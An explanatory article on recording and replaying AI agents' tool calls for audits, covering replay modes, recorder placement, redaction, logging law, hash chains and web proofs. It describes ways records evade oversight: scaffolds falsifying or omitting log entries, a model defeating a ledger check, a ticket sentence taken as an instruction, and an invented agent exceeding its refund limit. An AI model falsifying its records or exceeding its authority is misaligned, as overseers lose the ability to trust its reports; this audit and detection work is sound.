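# Recording and replaying tool calls to audit AI agents

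## How recording and replay moved from software testing to AI agents

Record and replay is a technique for rerunning a computer program under the conditions of its first run. During the first run, a recorder stores the input the program receives from outside. On the second run, the program receives the stored input instead of new input. Programmers have long tested and debugged ordinary software this way. More recently, researchers and companies have applied the technique to AI agents, and an auditor can use it to work out why an agent did what it did.

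An agent is a language model running in a loop that lets it call tools and read their results. The model only produces text. A tool call is a request from the model that gives a tool name and arguments, such as a request to look up a certain order. The scaffold, an ordinary program around the model, builds the prompts, carries out the tool calls and keeps the agent's state. One complete run of an agent on a task is a session, and the ordered record of its steps is the trajectory. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model working together.

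Consider an invented session in which a customer-support agent deals with one complaint:

1. It reads the customer's ticket.
2. It looks up the order.
3. It fetches the company's refund policy.
4. It refunds $120, although the policy allows $80.
5. It emails the customer.
6. It reads the customer's reply.
7. It closes the ticket.

An auditor asks why the agent refunded $120 when the limit was $80. The model may have read the limit and disregarded it. The policy tool may have returned an old page with a higher limit, or the scaffold may have cut a long policy short before the limit appeared. The ticket may also have contained a sentence that the model took for an instruction. Someone who has only the model, even the exact version, cannot tell these explanations apart, because they differ in what the tools returned and what the scaffold did with it.

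Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, writes an execution as a list of triples:

τ = [(t₁, a₁, r₁), …, (t_L, a_L, r_L)]

Here t is the name of a tool, a is its arguments and r is the result it returned. The model supplies the names and arguments, and the results come from databases, websites and payment services. Each result normally becomes part of the model's next prompt, so one different result early on can change every later call. The number of calls, L, may also differ from run to run.

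Anthropic's guide also distinguishes a session's transcript from its outcome, which matters for audits. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The guide's sample test for a refund agent therefore checks that the refund call was for no more than $100, that the agent based its reply on the policy it had fetched, and that the company's records show a processed refund.

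Rerunning an agent to investigate what it did rarely reproduces the original session. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), which describes a system for turning recorded agent failures into tests, gives three reasons: models do not repeat their outputs exactly, tools read data that has since changed, and retries change how many times a step runs.

### Mocks, cassettes and rr

Test engineers met a version of this problem long before AI agents. *Test Doubles*, Trenk and Bly's chapter on testing practice at Google, gives the example of an online shop that charges credit cards. Testing that code against the real card service would incur transaction fees, so the programmer substitutes a test double, a stand-in for the real service. The simplest one approves every charge. A stub returns preset values, while a fake is a small working version of the service, such as a database kept only in memory.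 Programmers often call all test doubles mocks.

Someone has to make up the answers a mock returns. Trenk and Bly recount that Google's engineers once mocked nearly everything and came to regret it because the tests needed constant upkeep and rarely found bugs. The engineers now prefer the real service wherever it is fast and predictable enough. Made-up answers are a worse problem for an audit, because a mock payment service that approves everything has no record of what the real one returned on the day of the $120 refund.

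The cassette deals with this by recording real responses. *Self Initializing Fake* (2009), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, is an early description of this method. The first time a test calls the fake, the fake forwards the call to the real service and saves the response, which it returns on later calls. The saved response goes stale, but according to the article this is mostly harmless because tests seldom need current data. An auditor wants the stale response because the agent acted on it. The article also describes a team that periodically sent the same requests to the real service and compared the new responses with the saved ones. An auditor can do the same to find out whether the policy page has changed since the session.

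The best-known tool of this kind is VCR, a library for the programming language Ruby that stores a test's web requests and their responses in a file called a cassette. It dates from 2010, and programmers had ported it to 15 other languages by the time rOpenSci's *vcr* (2018) introduced a version for the statistical language R. The first time a test runs, it sends its requests over the network and VCR records the responses, so later runs can read them from the cassette without a connection.

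A setting controls what happens when a program makes a request that is not on the cassette, and it matters a great deal for an agent that can move money. VCR.py's *Usage*, the documentation of a Python version, lists four modes. The "none" mode replays recorded requests and raises an error for anything new; the documentation recommends it for code that makes potentially dangerous requests. The "new_episodes" mode also replays recorded requests, but it sends new ones to the real service and records them. The default, "once", blocks new requests if the cassette file exists and records afresh if it does not. The "all" mode never replays anything. An auditor who re-runs the refund session in the default mode and mistypes the name of the cassette file may therefore send real requests to the payment service.

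*Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026), from the software company Docker, applies the cassette to agents. Docker's tool for running agents, cagent, sits between the agent and the model provider, saves each request and response, and can later replay the responses without a network connection. Docker suggests that users who run into a fault record the session and send the cassette to the support team. The cassette holds only the traffic with the model provider, so an auditor of the refund session also needs a recording of the scaffold's separate exchanges with services such as a payment service.

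Replay debuggers record at a much lower level. rr, which developers at Mozilla built to study intermittent failures in the Firefox browser, records a whole Linux program. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes a boundary between the program's own computation and the kernel, the core of the operating system. A processor will repeat the computation almost perfectly if it gets the same inputs. The program must go through the kernel to read a file or receive data from the network, so rr logs everything that crosses from the kernel into the program.

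When a program reads a file during recording, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Linux pauses the program and notifies rr, the kernel reads the file, and rr saves the resulting changes to the program's memory and the processor's registers. On replay, rr lets the program run up to the same instruction, skips it, and writes in the saved changes. The program continues as if it had just read the file, although no file is opened. Similarly, if the program deleted a file or sent a message during recording, on replay it receives the old result without repeating the operation. rr also has to reproduce timing, so it runs one of the program's threads at a time and logs when it switches between them.

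O'Callahan and colleagues measured that rr slows programs that do little in parallel by less than a factor of two, and the project's site reports a slowdown as low as a factor of 1.2 for Firefox's test suites.

O'Callahan and colleagues also assume that the programs they record will have bugs but will not maliciously try to subvert the recording or the replay. The assumption matters because rr leaves an opening in the sandbox of any program it records, and a hostile program that knew of the opening could escape through it. The assumption is reasonable for Firefox, but harder to accept for an agent that can run commands on the machine where the recorder keeps its files, or that has read a hostile web page. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), an open-source recorder for agents, does not make this assumption. Once the agent has run, it treats the recording as untrusted input, and it removes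 and logs any links or device files that the agent's process planted there.

### Four ways to run a session again

"Record and replay" has a second meaning in work on agents, which matters to an auditor choosing software. In *Get Experience from Practice*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose AgentRR, which records a successful session, condenses it into a reusable "experience" and uses that to guide an agent through similar tasks later. They want agents to be cheaper to run and more reliable. For example, a large model might record a task once so that a small model on a phone can repeat it. *Good to Go* (2026) names rr and VCR-style cassettes as its forerunners, but its method also fills the recorded steps with new values and carries them out. Replay in this sense takes new actions, so using it on the refund session could issue another refund.

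The useful idea in rr for an audit is the boundary between what runs again and what comes from the recording. rr always puts this boundary in the same place and repeats one execution exactly, but an auditor replaying an agent can choose where to put it. Four choices are worth naming separately, and the scaffold's code runs in all of them.

| Kind of re-run | Model outputs | Tool responses |
|---|---|---|
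| Full playback | Recorded | Recorded |
| Recorded-response re-run | Fresh | Recorded |
| Prefix replay | Recorded up to a chosen step, then fresh | Recorded up to the same step, then from another source |
| Live re-run | Fresh | Fresh |

These names are not standard. Khatchadourian, for instance, uses "replay" for any repeated run under a stated configuration, even one with live tools, and asks only that the experimenter state what stayed fixed.

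Full playback tests the scaffold. Chawla and Koul, who call it full replay, use it to check the code between the calls against real recorded inputs. On six recorded incidents, it made no model calls and gave identical results in 20 repetitions, but the test was easy because it used a simulated model with fixed outputs. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes a stricter version in ActiveGraph, a system that logs each step of an agent as an event. ActiveGraph compares the re-run with the log event by event and stops at the first difference, which exposes, for example, a component that reads the computer's clock. In the refund session, full playback would show whether the scaffold builds the same prompt from the recorded policy page and turns the recorded model output into the same request for $120. It gives no new information about the model's reasons, because the model never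 runs.

To learn about the model, the auditor runs it again while the tools return their recorded responses. Khatchadourian calls this a controlled replay. It can show whether the model, given the same ticket, order and policy, refunds $120 every time or only once in fifty runs, and whether a newer model would do the same. But the model may make different requests this time. If it asks to refund $80, the recording has only the payment service's response to a request for $120. Such a call is a miss, and Khatchadourian warns that a list of recorded responses is not enough without a rule for handling misses.

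Auditors use prefix replay to ask what would have happened if something in a session had been different. The auditor follows the recording through step 3, changes something there, perhaps by making the $80 limit more prominent in the policy text, and lets the session continue from that point without the recording. Nakajima's ActiveGraph does this by copying the log up to a chosen event and starting a new branch, called a fork. A fork that changes one setting at step 150 of a 200-step session reruns only the steps from 150 onwards, since the earlier model and tool responses come from the log. The steps after the fork need new tool responses, which can come from real tools, so the auditor has to decide beforehand what those tools may access or change.

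Chawla and Koul generalise the idea with cut-point replay, in which any chosen set of calls runs live and the rest come from the recording. One of their six incidents is a $120 refund whose amount came from the order's identification number. The test takes the model's first output from the recording and runs the refund tool live, once as it was and once with a cap on the amount. The uncapped tool failed and the capped one passed. The tests for the other five incidents also distinguished faulty code from repaired code. A comparison test that took every response from the recording failed both versions, because the tool's code never ran. An auditor who wants to know whether a repaired tool would have stopped the refund therefore has to run that tool live. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, so their six successes are evidence that the method works as designed, but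 little evidence of how many faults it would catch elsewhere.

A live re-run, which uses nothing from the recording, is the right way to find out how the deployed agent behaves now but a poor way to explain a past session. By the time of the audit, the ticket is closed, the order already shows a refund, the policy text may have changed, and the provider may have changed the model without notice. If the agent refunds $80 today, any of these could be the reason. Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls running the agent again "a new experiment, not a reproduction". Unless the auditor first disconnects the agent from the real payment and email services, the customer in the refund session may also get a second refund and a second email.

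## What to record while the agent works

Every kind of re-run except a live one depends on what a recorder stored during the original session. The agent's operators therefore have to decide where to put the recorder and what it should keep before they know which session an auditor will ask about.

### Where the recorder sits

In the refund session, the scaffold exchanges data with a model provider, a ticket system, an order database, a policy website, a payment service and an email service. A recorder can copy these exchanges at four points.

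| Position | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the scaffold | Each model call and tool call, with its arguments and result | Tools that nobody connected to the recorder; connections that a script opens for itself |
| Proxy between the agent and its tools | The exact requests and responses that programs send through it | Tools that run inside the scaffold; programs that ignore the proxy; what the scaffold does to a response afterwards |
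| Network | The destination, time and size of every connection that leaves the machine | The contents of encrypted traffic; anything that stays on the machine |
| Operating system | Programs starting, files opening and connections, including those of scripts | Usually the contents of encrypted traffic; which tool call an operation belonged to |

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, record inside the scaffold. Their system, SymTrace, works with three frameworks for building teams of agents. It installs hooks, pieces of code that run whenever the framework calls a model or a tool. Each request still goes to the live service, and SymTrace stores a copy of the request and the result. The record is easy to read because it describes the session as a series of model and tool calls, but it misses any call without a hook. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client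 AI spans*, part of an open-source format for monitoring data, advises developers to add recording by hand for tool calls that automatic hooks do not cover.

Shell commands leave the most serious gap in the record. Suppose the refund agent uses a shell command to run a script that contacts the payment service. The hook records the command and whatever the script prints. But the script opens its own connection, so the hook misses the request for $120 and the service's response unless the script prints them.

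A proxy catches the request only if the script uses the proxy. A network recorder shows that the machine contacted the payment service at 14:03, but encryption hides the amount. An operating-system recorder also shows which script made the connection, but not the amount, because programs normally encrypt data before passing it to the kernel. An auditor can recover the amount with a replay debugger such as rr, because the unencrypted text reappears in the program's memory during replay. A gateway can also decrypt the traffic if the agent's machine trusts the gateway's certificate. However, programs that accept only the service's own certificate will then refuse to connect, so the recorder will change what happens in the session.

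A simpler remedy is to block every network route out of the agent's machine except the one through the proxy. A script that doesn't use the proxy then fails to connect instead of moving money unrecorded.

It is often better to use two recorders than one, even when the agent runs no shell commands. For example, if the scaffold shortens a policy page, a proxy in front of the policy website stores the whole page, while a hook on the model call stores the shortened text in the prompt. The auditor needs to compare the two records to see what the scaffold cut.

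Some model providers also run tools such as web search on their own servers. The operator can't record those exchanges directly and has only what the provider includes in the model's response.

### The fields a re-run needs

For each model call, the recorder should keep the exact text the scaffold sent. That includes the instructions, the earlier messages in order, any required response format, and the tool definitions, which give each tool's name, purpose and arguments. Storing a prompt template and its variables separately is riskier, because a later version of the scaffold may combine them differently.

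The record should have separate fields for the model that the program requested and the model that produced the response. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes this distinction because a request for "gpt-4" may get a response from "gpt-4-0613". Even so, a name may not identify a fixed version. Luan and colleagues requested "deepseek-v4-flash" throughout their experiments, but their records do not confirm which provider served it or which revision ran, so they do not claim that the model name or the settings made their runs reproducible.

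The recorder should take settings from the outgoing request, not from a configuration file. Khatchadourian found that the two differed in his own experiments. His logs for two Claude models listed a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and zero keeps it to a minimum. But the program had left temperature out of its requests, so the models ran at the provider's default.

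For each tool call, the recorder should store the arguments, the full response and any error message. It should also store each retry as a separate attempt. If a refund request times out and a second one succeeds, the payment service may have acted on both, but an auditor would have no reason to suspect this if the log showed only the success. The recorder should also distinguish an empty response from a missing one, so that an auditor can tell whether a search found nothing or the recorder lost the result.

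The record should also include how the scaffold interpreted the model's output. When Khatchadourian's scaffold could not find a valid decision in the model's text, it filled in a default, which was "investigate" in one task and "quarantine" in the other. The logs do not distinguish these defaults from the model's decisions, so a reader could blame the model for a default the scaffold filled in.

Luan and colleagues guarantee an accurate replay only if the recorder captures every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the agent's state. Clock readings and random values are easy to overlook. For example, a scaffold might check whether an order is less than 30 days old before it offers a refund. If the re-run uses today's date, the scaffold may take a different path even though every recorded response is the same. A scaffold that gives each request a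 random identifier will also produce requests that differ from the recorded ones.

Finally, the recorder needs to save the initial state, including the agent's stored memory, its working files, and the exact versions of the scaffold and the libraries it uses. If the operator has since updated the scaffold without saving the old version, they may be unable to replay the run even with every response recorded.

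### One session as a replay bundle

SymTrace packages this material as a replay bundle:

S = ⟨T, s₀, c, G, O, R⟩

- T is the task, here the instruction to deal with the customer's complaint.
- s₀ is the initial state.
- c is the runtime configuration.
- G = (V, E) is a graph of dependencies. V is the set of events, and E contains a link from one event to another that used its result or followed from its decision.
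- O is the order in which the events took place.
- R is the list of boundary records, which hold the requests and results of the model and tool calls.

G and O are separate because the dependencies may allow more than one order. For example, the model may request the order details and the refund policy in the same output. Neither lookup depends on the other, so G allows either to come first, and O records which did. O must still be consistent with the graph, so if E contains a link from event vᵢ to event vⱼ, then i < j.

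At each model or tool call v, SymTrace saves the request xᵥ and the configuration λᵥ and lets the live call go ahead. It then adds (v, xᵥ, λᵥ, yᵥ) to R, where yᵥ is the result, and returns yᵥ to the agent. Step 4 of the refund session might produce this record:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Event v | Event 8, a tool call by the support agent, dependent on event 7 |
| Request x | Tool: issue_refund; order: A-1047; amount: 120.00 USD; idempotency key: rf-5c19 |
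| Configuration λ | Tool version 3.2; live payment account; 10-second timeout; credential "payments-2", secret removed |
| Result y | Status 200; refund RE-881 succeeded; amount: 120.00 USD |
| Execution metadata | Attempt 1; sent 14:03:07.112 UTC; answered 14:03:07.890 UTC; no error |
| Text passed to the model | "Refund of $120.00 issued." |

The idempotency key is an identifier that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid acting on it twice. The last row extends SymTrace's format to cover scaffolds that shorten or reword a response before the model reads it.

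Events 1 to 6 are the model and tool calls of the first three steps, and event 7 is the model call that produced the refund request. The auditor can answer some questions from the neighbouring records before re-running anything. If the refund request in event 7's output is for $120, the scaffold did not change the amount. Event 6 contains the policy page as the website returned it, and event 7's prompt contains the page as the model received it. If the $80 limit appears in event 6 but not in event 7's prompt, the scaffold removed it. If it appears in both, the model received the limit and still generated a request for $120.

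The bundle does not contain a copy of the program's memory, so SymTrace restarts the agent's code and lets it rebuild its state from the recorded results. This works only if the code always does the same thing with the same inputs. The bundle also cannot reproduce the payment because, as Luan and colleagues point out, a stored success message does not recreate the change in the outside service. If the agent later looks up refund RE-881 in a fresh test copy of the payment service, it will find nothing unless the operator has also restored the service's data.

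### What poor records cost

Khatchadourian's logs consistently kept the names of the tools that each agent used, but not their arguments and results. In one case, the agent called a tool for escalating the problem to a human in only one of three runs, and the logs cannot show whether the escalation went through or why the runs diverged. When the agent's decision changed between runs of the same case, which is when an auditor would most want detail, the program rewrote the logs for that case and left the lists of tool outputs empty. As a result, nobody could compare arguments and results or check whether the evidence supported the agent's answers. Khatchadourian warns that hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, are no substitute for the contents themselves. A hash can reveal that a response changed, but nobody can use it to recover a detail such as an $80 limit.

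An auditor also has to find the right files. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliable Before Profitable* with QuantHarness, a system in which AI agents turn a written request into a trading strategy and test it on past market data. A reviewing agent called the Judge then recommends whether to accept the strategy. QuantHarness keeps the instructions for each stage, the results of tool calls, the decisions, and outputs that later failed a check.

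Mao and colleagues gave a language model 44 run records to audit, each in three versions. The organised version had descriptive file names, links between related files and an index by type of evidence. The unorganised version had the same contents under numbered labels, and the third had only the final strategy and summary files. A program then used the files the model found to repeat the tests on the strategy and work out whether QuantHarness had authorised its acceptance.

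| Version | Required evidence found | Successful replays |
|---|---|---|
| Organised files | 100.0% | 44 of 44 |
| Same files, unorganised | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The design of the test contributed heavily to the zero for the unorganised files. The auditor needed at least 21 different items but could make only twelve lookups, and only the organised version let it fetch several types of evidence in one lookup. All the necessary files were there, so a person with more time could probably have found them. With the final files alone, more searching would not have helped, because the intermediate files were missing. The "replay" was also narrower than a re-run of an agent, because it reused the Judge's saved recommendation instead of running the Judge again. The experiment supports keeping and indexing intermediate files, but it does not show that doing so makes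 an agent's behaviour repeatable.

### What standard monitoring leaves out

Many companies already collect monitoring data from their agents, but the default settings may leave out most of what a re-run needs. OpenTelemetry records each operation as a span. In the span for a tool call, the tool's name is a recommended field, while the arguments and result are optional and the operator has to switch them on. The result field applies only to successful calls. For a failed call, the convention requires only a class of error, such as "timeout" or "500", so the full error message may be lost. Under these defaults, the span for step 4 would show that the agent called the refund tool, but not that it refunded $120.

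Recording prompts and model outputs is also optional. OpenTelemetry allows recording software to filter or shorten them, and it recommends against storing tool definitions by default because they can be large. An operator who wants to re-run sessions has to turn on recording for all of these and check that nothing shortens the text.

For live systems with sensitive or bulky data, OpenTelemetry suggests storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it on the span. A hook can upload the content, and it should run even when the monitoring system discards a session's spans to save space. The hook may also alter the messages before the software records them, so an operator should save the original text first. OpenTelemetry labelled these conventions as still in development and, according to *Moved*, now keeps them in a separate repository, where operators should check the current field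 names.

### Passwords, tokens and personal data

A complete recording of the refund session contains the customer's name, email address and complaint, and perhaps a credential that can issue refunds. The recorder should remove passwords and access tokens before it writes anything to disk. A re-run that takes its tool responses from the recording contacts no outside service, so it doesn't need a working credential. The recorder should still keep a label identifying the credential, such as "payments-2", because the credential's permissions determined what the agent could do.

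Tokens can also appear partway through a session. If a login response contains a token and the next five requests use it, the recorder should replace it with the same placeholder in all six places. Otherwise, during replay, the scaffold will send the value from the recorded login response in requests that don't match the recorded ones.

Personal data is harder to remove because the model read it. Consistent placeholders usually do little harm in full playback, where the model does not run. In a recorded-response re-run, however, the model reads the altered text and may behave differently for that reason alone. Heavy redaction of the ticket could delete the sentence that the model wrongly treated as an instruction. Even a replacement of a different length may change where the scaffold cuts off a document, and a made-up card number may fail a validity check.

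The safest arrangement is to keep an encrypted original that few people can open and a redacted copy for everyday work. Each redaction should leave a visible mark so that nobody mistakes it for an empty field. If only the redacted copy survives, the auditor can try several replacement names to see whether the model's decision depends on them.

### Logging law and how long to keep records

The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used for recruitment or credit scoring. A shop's refund agent probably falls outside this class. Article 12, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation in use.

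These duties do not apply yet. The original compliance date was 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published an amendment that postponed it, according to the law firm Garrigues. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

Logs that satisfy Article 12 may be useless for a re-run. The appliedAI Institute notes in its guidance on record-keeping that the Act does not specify which data to record, apart from a short list for remote biometric identification. A log of times, tool names and error codes might meet the monitoring purposes without containing a single prompt or tool response. Technical standards may eventually settle the details, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards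 meant to support the high-risk rules, on quality management, had appeared and the others were still in development.

In the EU AI Act's original 2024 text, Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. EU data-protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. For a refund agent, a sensible minimum is the period in which a customer or bank can dispute a payment. After that, the operator can delete the prompts and responses but keep the tool names, times and amounts. Automatic deletion should stop for any session that someone complains about. The operator should also keep each version of the scaffold for as long as it keeps the recordings made with that version.

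## Checking that the recording is complete and genuine

A replay repeats whatever is in the recording, including its errors. Before re-running the refund session, the auditor should check whether the recorder captured every call, whether anyone changed the recording afterwards, and whether the payment service and the policy website really sent the responses stored under their names. These checks should be done separately because a recording can pass one and fail another.

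### Missing calls

A recording with a missing call can look normal. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested which checks reveal the gap. It gave two small language models eight invented accounting cases and ran each case three times per model, for a total of 48 runs. In four cases the model had to look up figures with three tools, while in the other four the prompt already contained the figures, so tool calls were optional.

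The dispatcher, the part of the program that carries out tool calls, logged each call as it finished. Another component then built the session record. Khatchadourian left the dispatcher's log unchanged and made two damaged copies of each session record, one without its first call and one without any calls.

| Check | Flagged, first call removed | Flagged, all calls removed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between repeats of a case | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
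| Correct format | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Required tool names present | 24 of 48 | 24 of 48 |
| Match with the dispatcher's log | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

The repeats still agreed perfectly because the same calls were missing from all of them. The format check accepted even an empty list, since an agent may use no tools. The check for required names worked only in the cases that required tools. Only the second log exposed every gap, and it raised no false alarms on the undamaged records.

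The dispatcher's log came from the same program as the session record, so if a script opens its own connection to the payment service, the refund could be missing from both. The auditor needs another record, made outside the scaffold.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no test of a single log can replace a second record. Suppose an agent issues two permitted refunds, and both are logged. In a second case, it also issues a forbidden third refund, which the scaffold leaves out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so any test that uses only the log must give the same result. If the result is that every refund was permitted, it is wrong in the second case.

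Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, built a second record for five coding agents to check against the scaffold's own. A proxy outside the scaffold logged all traffic with the model, and another logger noted every program that started and every file that changed. The researchers compared the two records, counting anything missing from the scaffold's record as an omission and anything found only there as an invention or a rewrite. In a test on three of the agents, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

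It also found a fault that nobody had planted. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the popular coding scaffold SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for multiple calls or an invalid argument left gaps in 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs in that test, although the records looked complete.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second one. One AI reader flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones, while panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. Operators will usually have to add a second recorder themselves, because none of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

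The position of the second recorder matters too. In another experiment, the researchers had a scaffold change the result of a failed software test to a pass before it reached either the model or the record, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result. The other logger had stored the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

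### Changes made after the session

A hash chain links the entries of a log so that a later edit leaves a trace. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls which tools an agent may use, each log entry stores its sequence number, the previous entry's hash and its own hash:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, and SHA-256 is a standard public formula for computing hashes. The first entry has no predecessor, so *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives it the fixed starting value "GENESIS".

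Suppose someone changes the refund in entry 8 from $120 to $80:

1. The auditor's program recomputes the hashes in order, and entries 1 to 7 match.
2. The altered entry 8 produces a hash that differs from the stored one, so the program reports a break.
3. If the editor also replaced the stored hash of entry 8, entry 9 still contains the old one, and the break moves there.
4. To hide the change, the editor has to recompute every hash from entry 8 to the end.

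Anyone who can write to the file can do this, because the formula needs no secret. One defence is to include a secret key in the calculation. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the check caught all 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries in a keyed chain. But the attacker in these tests did not have the key, and an operator who holds it can still rewrite the whole log.

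The stronger defence is to give the latest hash to someone outside the operator's control. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric, for example, adds a trusted timestamp to each sealed session. The recorder should deposit the number of entries along with the hash. As *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so an operator could delete everything after step 3 of the refund session and the first three steps would still pass. A deposit protects only the entries recorded before it, so for an agent that moves money, it makes sense to deposit a hash after every payment.

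A chain can still allow an operator to delete personal data. aiAuthZ computes its chain from hashes of the messages, so the operator can erase a customer's complaint when the retention period ends and still verify the rest of the log.

However, a recorder can also hash a false entry. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record of aider, a coding agent, and made aider falsify the record as it ran. It left out a model reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. All 28 records passed the hash chain check, but comparing them with the outside ledger exposed the falsification in every one.

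### Responses the service never sent

The refund agent fetches the policy page over TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. A saved copy of the encrypted traffic does not prove what the website sent. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which documents an open-source tool for proving the origin of web data, explains that both ends of a TLS connection hold the same secret keys. The agent's machine can therefore forge a response that looks authentic.

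The simplest solution would be for the service to sign its responses. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for every call, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. The receipt contains hashes of the request and response, so an auditor could check a recording against it. Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to issue such receipts, and that a service could collude with the operator. Receipts signed by the agent's own software, as in Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), are easier to introduce. They expose tool calls that the model invented, but an operator who controls the software could still falsify records undetected.

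Web proofs work without the service's cooperation. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, use them to check an agent whose operator may be dishonest. For the policy page, the procedure would be:

1. The agent's machine connects to the website together with a notary, a server run by someone else. Each holds only part of the connection's keys, so neither can complete the connection alone.
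2. The two carry out the encryption jointly, using a method that lets them compute a result without revealing their inputs to each other. Only the agent's machine can read the page.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange, a short code that fixes the contents without revealing them.
4. The operator later gives the auditor the page and the signed commitment, and can hide parts such as passwords.
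5. The auditor checks that the page matches the commitment, that the notary signed it, and that the server's certificate belongs to the policy website.

If the notary was honest, the auditor knows that the website sent this page. The proof does not show that the scaffold passed the page to the model unchanged. The operator also chooses which proofs to hand over, and Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that it could present an old proof as a new one. An outdated policy page with a higher limit would pass the check unless the proof also included a reliable timestamp.

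TLSNotary's FAQ describes the protocol as free of trust assumptions, which is true only for someone who takes part in the connection. An auditor who checks the recording weeks later has to trust that the notary kept its signing key safe and did not help the operator invent the exchange. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) suggests requiring signatures from several independent notaries to reduce this risk. The operator has to arrange for any notary before the session, because none can be added afterward.

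Grigor and colleagues measured the delay on short calls to language models. They also tested an alternative with less overhead, a proxy inside trusted hardware, which is a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it is running.

| Model | Direct call | Trusted-hardware proxy | Web proof, 1st call | Web proof, 32nd call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
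| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |

Web proofs get slower as a session goes on because each request to the model includes the whole conversation so far. The hardware proxy is faster, but it handles the readable text, so a flaw in the hardware could expose passwords. Grigor and colleagues therefore recommend it for public data, which means it would suit a published refund policy better than a payment request.

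These tests ran in a data centre with a fast connection to the notary. On simulated consumer connections, TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) found that a web proof for a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response took 3.6 seconds over fibre and 14.5 seconds over cable. On slow connections, uploading about 30 MB of data before the exchange could begin took most of the time. A faster mode, in which the notary relays the encrypted traffic, took 1.0 to 1.6 seconds, but it depends on an extra assumption about the security of the network path, according to TLSNotary's *Introduction*.

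The software is also still maturing. TLSNotary released its first beta on 14 November 2026. It supports TLS 1.2 but not the newer 1.3, and its developer, PSE, lists work on 1.3 as paused in its roadmap, *TLSNotary*. Peer, a payment application, has replaced web proofs with trusted hardware. TLSNotary reports that Peer switched because this cut its verification time from about thirty seconds to under one. For now, an operator might reserve web proofs for the few responses most likely to decide a dispute.

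### Comparing the recording with outside records

Payments and emails leave records at other companies, which give the auditor an easier way to check the recording. The auditor needs to know that every recorded payment happened and that none is missing. Zhao shows why both matter with an invented case in which an agent's signed log passes its integrity check and lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway lists four.

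In the refund session, the auditor should get a list of every refund made with the credential "payments-2", directly from the payment service if possible. The list should extend beyond the end of the session, in case a request that timed out went through later. The refund number and idempotency key are better than the amount for matching refunds to the recording, because two customers may each receive $120 on the same day.

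| Recording | Payment service's list | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| RE-881, $120 | RE-881, $120 | The refund happened as recorded |
| RE-881, $120 | RE-881, $80 | Someone altered the recording, or the scaffold logged the wrong amount |
| RE-881, $120 | No such refund | The response was false, or came from a test account |
| No entry | RE-882, $120 | The recorder missed a retry or a script, or someone else used the credential |

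Each refund on the service's list should match only one entry in the recording. Otherwise, one real refund could seem to confirm two recorded ones. Dai and colleagues found this problem when they asked a model that knew their comparison rules to get false entries accepted. All 35 attempts that copied a genuine sentence succeeded, because the check tested only whether the text appeared somewhere in the ledger. After they changed the check so that each ledger entry could confirm only one entry in the record, the model's next 50 attempts all failed.

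An unmatched refund does not prove that the agent acted outside its recording. In Zhao's case, the fourth email came from an account that people could also use, so it is undecided who sent it. Giving each agent its own credential avoids this problem. Zhao also leaves a case undecided if the log that would settle it is lost, and reports the loss as a separate failing.

One refund above $80 would disprove a claim that the agent always kept to the limit. To confirm the claim, the auditor needs a list of every refund the agent could have made, including those through any other payment account.

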